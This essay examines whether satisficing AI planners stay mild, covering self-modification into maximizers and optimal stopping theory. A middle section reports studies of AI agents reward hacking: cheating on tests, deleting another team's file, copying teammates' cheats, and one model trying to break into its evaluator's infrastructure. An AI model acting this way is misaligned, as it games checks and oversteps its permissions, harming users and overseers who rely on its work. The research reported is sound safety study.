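In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI system that only has to make ten paperclips but may keep acquiring resources to become more certain that it has, according to *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter. That system is a capped maximizer. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues write in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that Bostrom also suggested having an AI satisfice expected reward instead. They thought this would work if the system found easy strategies before extreme ones. But an AI told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability might first consider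 making as many as physically possible, and that plan may well meet the threshold. Taylor and colleagues add that Bostrom acknowledged this flaw.

Less extreme plans would also pass. Suppose a factory's output is normally distributed around its target, with a standard deviation of 5% of the target. Aiming for about 1.46 million paperclips, 18% more than necessary, would meet the 99.9% requirement. The outcome therefore depends on whether the planner finds this plan or the maximizing plan first.

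Natural search orders can lead to either an extreme plan or a modest one. "As many as possible" is short to state, and it saves the planner from working out how large a margin it needs. A planner that starts with the plans most likely to succeed would also favor it, because a larger output makes a shortfall less likely. A planner that starts with the cheapest plans would probably reach the modest factory order long before it considered taking over the world's steel supply. The example shows that a threshold does not guarantee moderation, but it gives no reason to think that extreme plans usually come first.

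### Becoming a maximizer

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argued that one particular drastic plan would be easy to find. An AI that can modify itself could reach its target by turning into a maximizer. His argument starts from the inequality

$$E[U \mid \text{a maximizer of } U \text{ exists}] \;\ge\; E[U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}],$$

where $E$ is the expected value and $U$ the utility. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So if the satisficer has some strategy that reaches its target, it could also become a maximizer and leave the strategy to its new self. If the strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple, Armstrong concluded, rewriting is the easier way to go.

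The inequality shows only that "become a maximizer" is an acceptable plan. Armstrong's conclusion also depends on the proposer generating simple plans early and on this plan being simple. One commenter made nearly the same point, that the conclusion follows if easy options come first and self-transformation is easy.

Even the inequality has exceptions. Armstrong allowed for one, in which other agents punish the AI for being a maximizer. A commenter thought that an AI making modest demands might succeed more often than one that provokes opposition by trying to take over the world. A maximizer could make modest demands too, but would have to convince others that it would stop there.

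Another commenter offered a case in which rewriting is the only way to reach the target. Sally, a satisficer on a game show, wants an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, for an expected $\frac{1}{2}(8) + \frac{1}{2}(9) = 8.5$. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer, who would hold out for ten and so raise the expectation to $\frac{1}{2}(8) + \frac{1}{2}(10) = 9$.

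Sally has this problem because she applies her threshold to one move at a time. If she evaluated whole plans, "turn down the nine and take the ten" would have an expected value of 9, and she could accept it without changing herself. Armstrong took this to mean that such a planner already behaves like a maximizer. It does on the game show, but only because the threshold equals the best result available. A commenter pointed out that when several strategies meet the threshold, the original rule for choosing among them still applies.

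The most direct reply to Armstrong is that a satisficer whose expected utility is already above its threshold gains nothing by becoming a maximizer. This is correct, and it makes the word "want" in Armstrong's title too strong. But the satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximizer either, so it could still do so if its proposer suggests that plan early. Armstrong also answered that a satisficer that already met its target without acting would never get anything done, so a useful one has to start below its threshold.

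Designers might try to give a satisficer a reason to stay as it is. One reader suggested that a satisficer would favor plans that keep it satisfied in the future. Armstrong replied that the definition includes no such preference and that his own attempts to add one had failed. An AI that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold could blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, because bad news could then no longer lower its estimate.

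Another suggestion was to make the satisficer meet targets for hundreds of things people care about. A plan that neglected something off the list would then probably damage something on it. This would remove bad plans from the acceptable set, whatever the search order, but it would also bring back much of the difficulty of specifying what people value.

By 2015 Armstrong had broadened his objection. An AI that needs only a minute to complete its task can do almost anything else as well, so becoming a maximizer is just one of very many acceptable plans. It could even become a maximizer of something unrelated to the task. This version is harder to dispute because it doesn't depend on a claim about which plans are simple. It also predicts less, since it leaves the satisficer's behavior undefined, whereas the 2011 argument gave designers a specific plan to expect.

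### Thresholds and self-modification

Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, describes what people hoped to get from satisficing. An AI asked to paint one car pink would paint one car pink and stop. A rule that accepts any policy with at least a 0.95 chance of success permits this behavior, but it also permits a policy with a 0.99999999 chance, which may involve enormous effort to rule out every conceivable failure.

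The article then describes satisficing as reflectively consistent, because a satisficer that reviews its own way of choosing will find it acceptable. But satisficing isn't reflectively stable, since the satisficer may also find a maximizer's way of choosing acceptable. If it builds a successor or rewrites part of its own code, nothing in the acceptance rule keeps the new version mild.

Optimization can return without full self-modification. Arbital points out that many steps of reasoning involve picking from a ranked list, and that taking the top item is just as easy as taking a random high-ranking one. For example, a programmer who needs a forecasting model with 90% accuracy might write a script that tries 500 settings and keeps the best. She satisficed when choosing the plan, since running the script was the first idea that seemed good enough, but the script itself maximizes. An AI agent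 that writes its own code can easily do the same.

Selection bits can miss this kind of optimization entirely. If "run a script that keeps the best" is a common plan in the base distribution, choosing it takes very little selection, however extreme the script's result. The assumption that the base distribution is harmless on average therefore has to cover everything its plans would cause.

Arbital makes an exception for satisficers whose reasoning consists entirely of fixed, known algorithms that don't maximize, and whose plans never set up any computation more complicated than a pocket calculator. This condition would rule out most coding agents. Alternatively, the acceptance test could reject plans that include hard optimization, but it would need a way to recognize them. Taylor and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear how to measure hard optimization.

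### Search order in training

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about how AI systems acquire their goals. Training is also a search, through possible settings of a neural network, with a loss function that scores the network's outputs. A network that pursues what the loss function measures can do as well in training as one that pursues something that only correlated with it in the training examples. Yudkowsky claims that the first well-scoring solutions a realistic training process finds will not be the ones that pursue the intended goal. As evidence he cites human evolution, which selected very consistently for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception.

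This is a claim about search order, because it concerns which of many passing networks the process reaches first. However, gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a single network in small steps rather than testing finished networks one by one, and it typically continues after performance has become good. Results about satisficers therefore don't carry over automatically. The evidence is also thin. As Yudkowsky writes, evolution is the only known case, and it changes genes and leaves each brain to learn for itself, whereas gradient descent changes the network's connections directly. He also mentions deep theoretical reasons but doesn't spell them out there.

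Even if Yudkowsky is wrong about which networks come first, training affects every later search by the finished system, because it determines which plans the network proposes early. If developers trained the network to achieve high scores on similar tasks, its first proposals will already tend to score well, and any threshold they add afterwards applies only to the plans it proposes.

### Premises about the proposer

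These arguments don't rule out mild satisficers. A satisficer won't choose an extreme plan if its proposer can't generate one, and Taylor and colleagues noted that many AI systems of the time were mild simply because they lacked resources and capabilities. That protection shrinks as the systems improve. With a capable proposer, mildness depends mainly on whether the property that makes a plan come up early also tends to make it mild. Familiarity probably does, at least for tasks that people perform routinely and safely. Ease is less reliable, as the example of the warehouse's alarms shows, and a high expected score is even less so.

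Armstrong's 2011 argument and Arbital's point about stability both depend on plans being able to start further searches. A planner that can only choose among delivery routes has no plan available that would make it a maximizer, and the worst it can do is return a bad route.

A search procedure can be powerful without being an agent with goals of its own. Constraint solvers, for example, fill in schedules or configurations to meet a list of requirements, and many stop at the first complete solution. An engineer can pause one halfway, inspect its state and work out its next step, even if she couldn't have predicted the final answer. There is no reason to expect such a program to acquire resources or deceive anyone.

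That transparency makes the process safer, but the answer can still be extreme. Suppose a hospital asks a solver to cover 30 night shifts and forgets to limit how many one nurse may work. Solvers often fill the slots in order and try the lowest-numbered value first, so nurse number 1 gets all 30 nights. This is the most uneven rota possible, even though the solver has no goal beyond the listed requirements and every step can be inspected. A manager would notice the problem immediately, but might miss a similar extreme in a plan with thousands of parts. If the plan were computer code, running it could also start a much less transparent process.

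### How often AI agents cheat

Research on reward hacking provides some evidence about real proposers. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. A successful hack is a false accept, a plan that passes although it is wrong or harmful. If models produce very different numbers of hacks on the same tasks, the tasks and their checks can't explain the difference.

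AI models differ widely in how often they cheat when run as agents. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rates among the 20 models were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The estimates for single models are imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise.

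The tracker reports cheating rates. It doesn't report the order in which agents considered their options or establish that they stopped at the first one that would pass, so it doesn't test satisficing directly. Some of the cheating is overstepping a boundary, which needn't involve a pass/fail check. The results do show that cheating can be rare or routine depending on the model.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied tasks that are closer to a threshold, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, by hacking into a simulated system within set rules. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat some of the time, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system outside the task. Cheating rates showed no clear trend with capability, and AISI concluded that training techniques, including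 alignment training, have a substantial influence. This is mildly encouraging for satisficing because it suggests that a stronger proposer won't necessarily cheat more. However, AISI's automated monitor may miss some attempts, and AISI warned that more capable models could find cheats that are harder to detect.

Prompts can also change the proposer. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved a cheat. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though cheating increased in four models. Cheating also shifted from web searches toward probing the test infrastructure,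 roughly as expected if discouraging one kind of shortcut makes models try the next kind sooner. The experiment didn't change search order alone, since the models also learned from the warning that the acceptance test was stricter.

An agent's recent experience can have an even larger effect. In experiments with about 20,000 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before any record of teammates' submissions existed, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", which suggests they weren't only learning what the test lets through. One explanation is that seeing a cheat moves it to the front of the search order, although the agents may also have imitated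 their teammates for other reasons.

Researchers could test this directly by logging every solution an agent tries, in order, on tasks where they know both the honest solutions and the hacks. Efroni's benchmark provides part of this setup because its coding tasks contain planted hacks that a program can reliably identify.

One of AISI's tasks had no honest solution because someone had accidentally misconfigured it. The model kept trying to cheat, to the point of writing and running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert and did no damage. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, since a flag is either right or wrong, but a rule for giving up might have ended the search before the model tried to get in.

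## When to stop: what optimal stopping theory says

AISI's model kept searching for a flag that no honest method could reach. Optimal stopping theory, a branch of probability, deals with when to end a search like that, by comparing what another look might gain with the resources it would use. It also provides a way to derive a satisficer's threshold, whereas the thresholds in the examples so far were simply picked.

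### The reservation value

Suppose a searcher draws plans at random. Each plan has a score $X$ from a known distribution $F$, and each look costs $c$, in the same units as the score. If the best score so far is $m$, one more look improves on it by $X - m$ when $X$ is larger, and by nothing otherwise. The average improvement is $E[(X-m)^+]$, where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. This average shrinks as $m$ rises, so at one particular score $r$ another look is worth exactly what it costs:

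$$c = E[(X - r)^+].$$

That score is the reservation value, $r$. A searcher should keep looking until it has a plan that scores at least $r$, then stop. The best procedure is therefore first-acceptable satisficing with threshold $r$.

Analyzing the whole search leads to the same equation as looking one step ahead, as the statistician Thomas Ferguson shows in *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter of his textbook on optimal stopping. If the searcher can't return to a rejected plan, each rejection puts the searcher back at the start, since the money spent is gone and the distribution hasn't changed. Let $V$ be the average net result of the best possible search from the start. Continuing is always worth $V$, so the searcher should accept a score exactly when it is at least $V$. This gives $V = E[\max(X, V)] - c$, which rearranges to $c = E[(X-V)^+]$, so $V$ and $r$ are the same number. Letting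 the searcher return to earlier plans changes nothing, because a score that was too low to accept before is still too low.

If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the average improvement on $r$ from one look is $(1-r)^2/2$. Setting this equal to $c$ gives $r = 1 - \sqrt{2c}$, for $c$ up to one half. Each look beats $r$ with probability $1 - r$, so the search takes $1/(1-r)$ looks on average.

| Cost per look | Threshold | Expected looks | Average accepted score | Average total cost |
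|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When the penalty for examining each plan falls by a factor of 100, the searcher examines ten times as many plans, and the gap between the threshold and the top score shrinks to a tenth of its size. If the plans come from a trusted base distribution, the selection rises from 2.3 bits to 5.6. Each fourfold reduction in the penalty adds one bit.

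The same thing happens with any distribution that has a top score. At every threshold below the top, another look might find a better score, so it is worth taking if the deduction per look, $c$, is small enough. If there is no top score, the threshold rises without limit as $c$ approaches zero. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the threshold is $\ln(1/c)$. Reducing $c$ from 0.02 to 0.0002 raises the threshold from 3.9 to 8.5 and the expected number of looks from 50 to 5,000.

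If a designer sets the threshold to balance the score against the cost of searching, the satisficer gets closer to a pure score maximizer as computing gets cheaper. It was already maximizing the score minus the cost of the search, and it settled for modest scores only because that cost was high.

In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon recalled that he had shown this equivalence in 1956 with the example of selling a house, five years before the economist George Stigler published an influential version about buying a used car. But Simon didn't want to rely on it, because a person who sets a threshold this way has to estimate the costs and returns of further search, in a situation that may already be too complicated to analyze. He instead based thresholds on aspirations, which rise and fall with experience.

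The source of an AI system's threshold therefore matters a good deal. The warehouse manager's 10% might come from a budget, in which case it would stay at 10% however cheap computing became. A threshold that the system recalculates from its own computing costs will rise as those costs fall, even if nobody asks for better plans.

### When no threshold is optimal

The reservation value depends on a known distribution, independent draws and a constant cost. In *Satisficing* (1975), the economist Roy Radner warned that some fairly simple search problems have an optimal policy that no aspiration level can describe, even one that changes with the results so far.

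Suppose an AI planner faces one of two kinds of task and doesn't know which. On a rigid task, every plan scores 50. On a flexible one, half the plans score 60 and half score 100. Each plan the planner evaluates takes 5 points off its final score. If the first plan scores 50, the task is rigid and the planner should stop. If it scores 60, the task is flexible and the planner should continue, because evaluating another plan will gain 20 points on average, before the 5-point deduction. The planner therefore accepts a 50 but turns down a 60. No fixed threshold can do this, because it ignores what each score reveals about the remaining plans.

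An agent can also learn from its failures when deciding whether to give up. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that a task has a solution, and that each attempt at a solvable task succeeds 20% of the time. Each attempt costs $1, and a success is worth $20, so the agent should continue as long as the next attempt has more than a 5% chance of success. Every failure makes it more likely that the task is impossible. After 15 failures, the next attempt has only a 4.8% chance of success, so the agent should quit. It only needs to look one step ahead, because the chance of success falls with each failure.

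AISI's agent would have needed a rule like this for its broken task. For the rule to work, the agent must count only honest solutions as successes. If getting the flag by any means counts, each new way of cheating has its own chance of success, which gives the agent a reason to keep trying.

### Pandora's boxes

So far, all the looks have been alike. Real searchers often have several sources to choose from, with different costs and prospects, and have to decide which to try first. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem. A searcher called Pandora has a number of closed boxes. She knows each box's cost and the distribution of the reward inside, and the rewards are independent. She can open boxes in any order, stop at any time, and keep the single best reward she has found. Her optimal strategy is short:

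1. Give each box $i$ an index $z_i$, which solves $c_i = E[(X_i - z_i)^+]$. This is the reservation value she would have if every box were like that one.
2. Open the closed box with the highest index.
3. If the best reward so far is higher than the index of every closed box, stop and take it. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The strategy uses the same indices to determine both the search order and the stopping point. Each index depends only on its own box, so adding a box does not change the other indices.

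Weitzman's example is about a company that wants a cheaper way to make a product. The alpha process costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The omega process costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. The company can use only one of them in the end. This version leaves out Weitzman's development times and interest rate to keep the arithmetic simple.

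The company should develop omega first because its index is higher, although most people would start with alpha, which by itself is worth 62.5 on average after costs, compared with 28 for omega. Alpha's index is 70, the solution to $15 = 0.5(100 - z)$, and omega's is 140, the solution to $20 = 0.2(240 - z)$. If omega works, the company stops, because 240 is more than alpha's index. If omega fails, the company develops alpha. This strategy earns 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with alpha. A company that started with alpha would always go on to develop omega, because even a saving of 100 is below omega's index, whereas starting with omega gives it a one in five chance of never paying for alpha. In Weitzman's full version, starting with omega is still better, by 56.3 to 55.9.

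Weitzman proved the rule by showing that swapping a lower-index box into first place always makes the result worse. Almost forty years later, according to the survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), Kleinberg and colleagues gave the rule a new interpretation, which caps each reward at its box's index. The index is defined so that the cost of opening a box equals the average amount by which its reward exceeds the cap. A searcher who always keeps a reward above its index therefore recovers the cost on average and is left with the capped reward, while one who sometimes passes up such a reward gets less. So no strategy can earn more than the average of the highest capped reward, and Pandora's rule earns exactly that. In the example, alpha's capped rewards are 70 and 55, and omega's are 140 and 0. The average of the highest is $0.2 \times 140 + 0.8 \times 62.5 = 78$, as before.

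Rewards below the index do not affect it, but a wider spread at the upper end raises it. Other things being equal, a searcher should therefore start with the riskiest boxes, in the hope of a big early success that ends the search. Weitzman called this a major result of the paper.

This result is awkward for anyone who hopes that an economical search will also favour mild plans. Suppose the warehouse can use two planning methods, each costing 1 per run. One reliably finds the 12% saving from re-timed loading. The other finds nothing nine times out of ten, and otherwise finds the 60% saving from stealing the neighbour's power. The reliable method has an index of 11 and the erratic one an index of 50, so Pandora's rule runs the erratic one first and ends the search if that run finds the 60% saving.

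When every success is worth the same amount $R$, as it is for a satisficer with a pass/fail test, the index of box $i$ is $R - c_i/p_i$, where $p_i$ is its probability of success. The best order is therefore from highest to lowest probability of success per unit of cost. For example, suppose a coding agent has one repair with a 60% chance of passing that takes ten minutes to test, and another with a 20% chance that takes two minutes. It should test the quick one first, which takes 10 minutes on average, compared with 10.8 for the reverse order.

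Weitzman acknowledged that the rule "does not readily generalize." If the company could afford to develop only one process, it should choose alpha, even though omega has the higher index. The rule also fails if opening one box reveals something about another, or if the searcher can open several at once. Both conditions are normal for AI, since plans from the same language model tend to share the same flaws and a data center can easily generate a hundred plans at once.

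### Searching with no way back

Some options disappear after a rejection, like a job applicant who accepts another offer. The secretary problem is the classic model of this situation. An employer wants to hire the best of $n$ applicants, interviews them in random order, and must hire or reject each one on the spot. The employer can compare each applicant with earlier ones but knows nothing about those still to come.

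The optimal strategy is to reject the first $k$ applicants and then hire the first one who is better than all the earlier ones. Suppose the best applicant is in position $i$, after the first $k$. The employer gets as far as position $i$ only if the best of the $i-1$ earlier applicants was among the first $k$, which has probability $k/(i-1)$. Averaging over all positions gives

$$P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=k+1}^{n} \frac{k}{i-1} \approx x \ln\frac{1}{x}, \qquad x = \frac{k}{n}.$$

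This probability is highest at $x = 1/e$, so the employer should reject about the first 37% of applicants and will then hire the best one about 37% of the time. With ten applicants, the employer rejects the first three and succeeds 39.9% of the time.

The wait is long because the goal is all-or-nothing, so the second-best applicant is worth no more than the worst. If the employer cares about the applicant's quality, and quality is uniformly distributed, the employer should pass over only about the first $\sqrt{n}$ of $n$ applicants, or roughly 10 out of 100 instead of 37.

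Prophet inequalities concern a searcher who knows more, namely the distributions the values are drawn from. This searcher, called the gambler, sees independent values one at a time and again cannot go back to an earlier one. A prophet sees all the values in advance and takes the highest. The inequalities give the share of the prophet's average that the gambler can guarantee.

In any fixed order the answer is one half, and a single threshold is enough. As Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-only Prophet Inequalities*, explain, the gambler only has to accept the first value above half the expected maximum. The proof is short. Let $M$ be the expected maximum, $T = M/2$ the threshold, and $p$ the probability that at least one value exceeds $T$. The gambler collects at least $T$ with probability $p$, which contributes $pT$. To this we can add the amount by which the accepted value exceeds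 $T$. Take any value $X_i$ and consider the cases in which no other value exceeds $T$. They have a probability of at least $1-p$, whatever $X_i$ turns out to be, and in all of them the gambler is sure to reach $X_i$. So

$$E[\text{gambler}] \;\ge\; pT + (1-p)\sum_i E[(X_i - T)^+] \;\ge\; pT + (1-p)(M - T) = \frac{M}{2}.$$

The second inequality holds because the sum of all the excesses is at least the excess of the largest value.

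No stopping rule can guarantee more than half the prophet's average reward in every fixed order. Suppose the first value is always 1, and the second is 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise 0. The gambler averages 1 by taking either one, while the prophet, who knows both values in advance, averages 1.99. If the gambler could see the second value first and take the 1 if that turned out to be 0, the gambler would also average 1.99. Choosing the order nearly doubles the reward in this case. *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D* (Peng and Tang, 2026) cites a 1983 proof by Hill that doing so can never more than double the reward.

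Researchers made rapid progress on the other orders in late 2026. The table shows the best guarantees as shares of the expected maximum, along with the limits no algorithm can exceed.

| Who sets the order | Best guarantee | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance | 0.7005 | 0.7235 |
| The gambler | 0.7450 | 0.7454 |

Peng and Tang's own algorithm gives the guarantee for a freely chosen order, which is now within 0.0005 of the limit. The limit comes from the case where all the values have the same distribution, so order makes no difference. Bubna and Chiplunkar (2022) had already proved in *Prophet Inequality* that choosing the order is strictly better than a random order. According to *Tight Bounds for Downward-Closed Prophet and Secretary Problems* (2026), the ranking also holds when the gambler may accept several items under a constraint.

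*Breaking 0.70 in Prophet Secretary Using Only the Mean* (Li, 2026) gives the best known result for random order. Li's algorithm needs only the expected maximum in advance. Its threshold starts at 74% of that value, falls to 46% two-fifths of the way through, and reaches zero at the end. For the first 84% of the time, a value must also be the highest so far to be accepted. The gambler can be choosy early on but has to settle for less as the remaining chances run out.

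When all the values have the same distribution, knowing only the expected maximum is nearly as useful as knowing the full distribution. Feng and colleagues guarantee 0.7419 of the expected maximum from this one number, compared with 0.7454 from the full distribution. A gambler who knows nothing about the distribution, and has few or no sample values to learn from, can't guarantee more than about 0.37 in a long sequence, which is the same $1/e$ as in the secretary problem.

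The four models differ in their assumptions as well as their goals:

| Model | Order | Can the searcher go back? | What the searcher must know | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation value | Irrelevant, since all draws are alike | Makes no difference | Distribution and cost | Score minus search cost |
| Pandora's boxes | The searcher chooses | Yes | Each box's distribution and cost | Score minus search cost |
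| Secretary problem | Random | No | Number of applicants | Best chance of getting the top applicant |
| Prophet inequality | Fixed, random or chosen | No | Distributions, or only the expected maximum | Share of the expected maximum |

An AI planner can usually store its earlier plans, so the first two models describe it better. The last two apply to options that expire, such as a quoted price.

### If an adversary sets the order

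A satisficer's proposer might choose a search order that works against it, and the secretary rule's guarantee doesn't survive this. An adversary can put the best applicant first, among those the employer always rejects. Switching to a cleverer rule doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the applicants get better and better up to some position, and everyone after that is poor. While the applicants are improving, the employer can't tell whether the current one is the best. The probabilities of stopping at each of the $n$ positions add up to at most 1, so for some position the probability is at most $1/n$, and the adversary puts the best applicant there. With 100 applicants, the employer's chance of choosing the best one falls from 37% to at most 1%.

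The reservation value fails more gradually. Its calculation treats every look as a fresh draw from $F$, so if a proposer holds back all the good plans, the satisficer can spend more on searching than any plan is worth.

The prophet inequality's threshold works even if an adversary sees all the values and chooses their order, because the proof doesn't depend on the order. A satisficer using this threshold would average at least half the expected maximum score, even with a malicious proposer, provided that the proposer can't alter or omit plans. The guarantee applies only to the score, so it doesn't limit a plan's side effects.

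Guarantees about gains also don't carry over to costs. *Competition Complexity of Min-Prophet Inequalities* (2026) considers a gambler who must accept one of several costs and wants a low one. A single bad draw can then be extremely high. Even if the options arrive in random order, a gambler who wants to come within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of the prophet's average cost may need extra copies of every option. The number of copies grows at least as fast as $\log(M/\epsilon)$, where $M$ is the average cost of the best single option divided by the prophet's average cost.

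### Sampling from language models

Best-of-$N$ sampling is a common way to get better answers from a language model. The model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, a reward model (a program trained to predict which responses people prefer) scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. When $N$ is fixed, the model writes as many responses for an easy prompt as for a hard one. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each response as a box to open and uses the reservation value to decide when to stop.

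The distribution of rewards for a new prompt is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it as it samples responses. After a minimum number of responses, it fits an exponential curve to the rewards in the upper half of the sample. It then calculates the reservation value from an optimistic version of that curve, and stops when the best response so far reaches this value. The optimism guards against stopping too soon because of a few poor responses, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Kalayci and colleagues proved that when rewards are exponentially distributed, the average loss from not knowing the distribution is at most about the size of the mean reward, apart from logarithmic factors, as long as the confidence bounds hold.

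Rewards also need a common scale, since a score of 3 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. The algorithm takes as its benchmark the reward that only the top 1% of responses to a prompt would reach. If the benchmark is $\kappa$, a response with reward $v$ has an "acceptance rate" of

$$\min\left\{ \frac{2e^{v}}{e^{v}+e^{\kappa}},\; 1 \right\}.$$

Any response at or above the benchmark scores 1, so the algorithm gains nothing by searching further once it has a response in the top 1%, however little compute another response would take. Kalayci and colleagues chose this cap to match the quality of ordinary best-of-N sampling, not as a safety measure.

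One variant replaces costs, which can be hard to estimate, with a target acceptance rate set by the user. This is useful when "good enough" is easier to define than the value of further improvement. With a target of 0.9, the algorithm accepts responses with rewards about 0.2 below the benchmark. It is almost a first-acceptable satisficer, except that it keeps revising its estimate of the benchmark, so a response that fell short at first can become acceptable later.

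The experiments used 100 prompts from each of two public datasets, AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. Each of the 1,600 combinations had 960 responses, which were replayed in 100 random orders so that no single order decided the result. At target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, the adaptive method needed 15–35% fewer responses than the fixed $N$ with the same average acceptance rate, and it saved the most at the strictest targets. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of responses, the adaptive method found the better response more than 54% of the time for most cost settings, counting ties as half.

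The adaptive method usefully reduces the number of responses generated, but it may not save time. It has to check each result before deciding whether to continue, whereas Best-of-N can generate all its responses at once. The experiments also measured quality only by the reward models' scores, so they don't show whether people would be equally happy with the answers.

Kalayci and colleagues sampled from one model at a time, which leaves no search order to choose. Later work returns to Weitzman's full problem. In *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026), each box is a different AI model that might handle a request, and a system can also commit to a model without first testing it. *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (2026) uses estimated indices to decide which model to query next and when to stop. In both, the index ranks the models, so one that occasionally produces very high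 scores moves up the search order.

A stopping rule can save computing without selecting for high scores. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) applies such a rule to language model testing, where evaluators often repeat every question a fixed number of times. The method stops repeating a question once the estimate of the model's performance is precise or stable enough, whether that estimate is high or low. In an illustrative evaluation with 200 questions and ten repetitions, it removed 57–97% of the planned trials, depending on the setting, and left the overall conclusions the same.

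### What the theory counts as value

In all the models that select a plan, value means the measured score. The formulas weigh the expected gain in score from another look against the penalty for looking, but they have no term for the point at which a higher score becomes dangerous. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and plans score above 0.95 only by doing serious damage that the score doesn't measure. With a penalty of 0.02 per look, the threshold is 0.8, and a quarter of the accepted plans are damaging. With a penalty of 0.0002, the threshold is 0.98, and all of them are. The larger penalty acts as an unintended safeguard because it lowers the threshold.

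Subtracting the damage from the score would correct the reservation value, but someone would first have to measure the damage. The formulas also assume that every score is correct, so they don't account for a test that sometimes passes bad plans.

Weitzman's model can also account for danger from the search itself. He notes in a footnote that the discount factor can represent the risk that opening a box causes "a catastrophic accident" that wipes out all rewards and ends the search. If developing omega carried such a risk and alpha didn't, the company should still develop omega first unless the risk were above about 13%. The threshold is this high because the formula counts only Pandora's own lost rewards, not harm to anyone else.

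## Where to set the threshold when the acceptance test makes mistakes

The stopping rules so far trust every score. Real acceptance tests pass some bad plans and fail some good ones, so a designer who sets a threshold has to know how much a pass is worth. That depends on three rates:

- the success rate $p$, the share of proposed plans that are correct;
- the true-accept rate $\tau$, the share of correct plans that pass the test;
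- the false-accept rate $f$, the share of wrong plans that pass.

A plan counts as correct here only if it does what its users want without causing serious harm.

### What a pass is worth

On any one try, the proposer offers a correct plan that passes with probability $p\tau$, and a wrong plan that passes with probability $(1-p)f$. Call the sum of the two $s$, the chance that the test accepts something. The precision of acceptance is the share of accepted plans that are correct:

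$$\frac{p\tau}{s} = \frac{p\tau}{p\tau + (1-p)f}.$$

A test with $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$ has a precision of 0.09/0.135, or 67%, when one proposed plan in ten is correct. On a harder task, where only one in a hundred is correct, precision drops to 0.009/0.0585, or 15%, because the 5% of wrong plans that pass outnumber the correct ones.

Passing the test multiplies the odds that a plan is correct by $\tau/f$, which is 18 here. Odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 2 to 11. To reach 95% precision on the harder task, the designer would need a test that passes only about one wrong plan in 2,000.

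A satisficer returns a correct plan on try $k$ if the first $k-1$ plans fail and the next one is correct and passes. This has probability $(1-s)^{k-1}p\tau$. Adding up the first $N$ tries gives the chance that it accepts a correct plan within $N$ tries:

$$\frac{p\tau}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

| Success rate | Tries | Correct plan accepted | Wrong plan accepted | No plan accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
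| 10% | 1 | 9.0% | 4.5% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 51.0% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| 10% | 100 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.9% | 5.0% | 94.2% |
| 1% | 10 | 7.0% | 38.3% | 54.7% |
| 1% | 100 | 15.3% | 84.4% | 0.2% |

More tries push the factor in brackets toward 1 but don't change the precision in front of it. If the tries are independent, a plan that passes on the hundredth try is exactly as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first, because earlier rejections don't affect later plans. On the harder task, the extra tries mostly turn runs that would have ended with no plan into runs that end with a wrong one.

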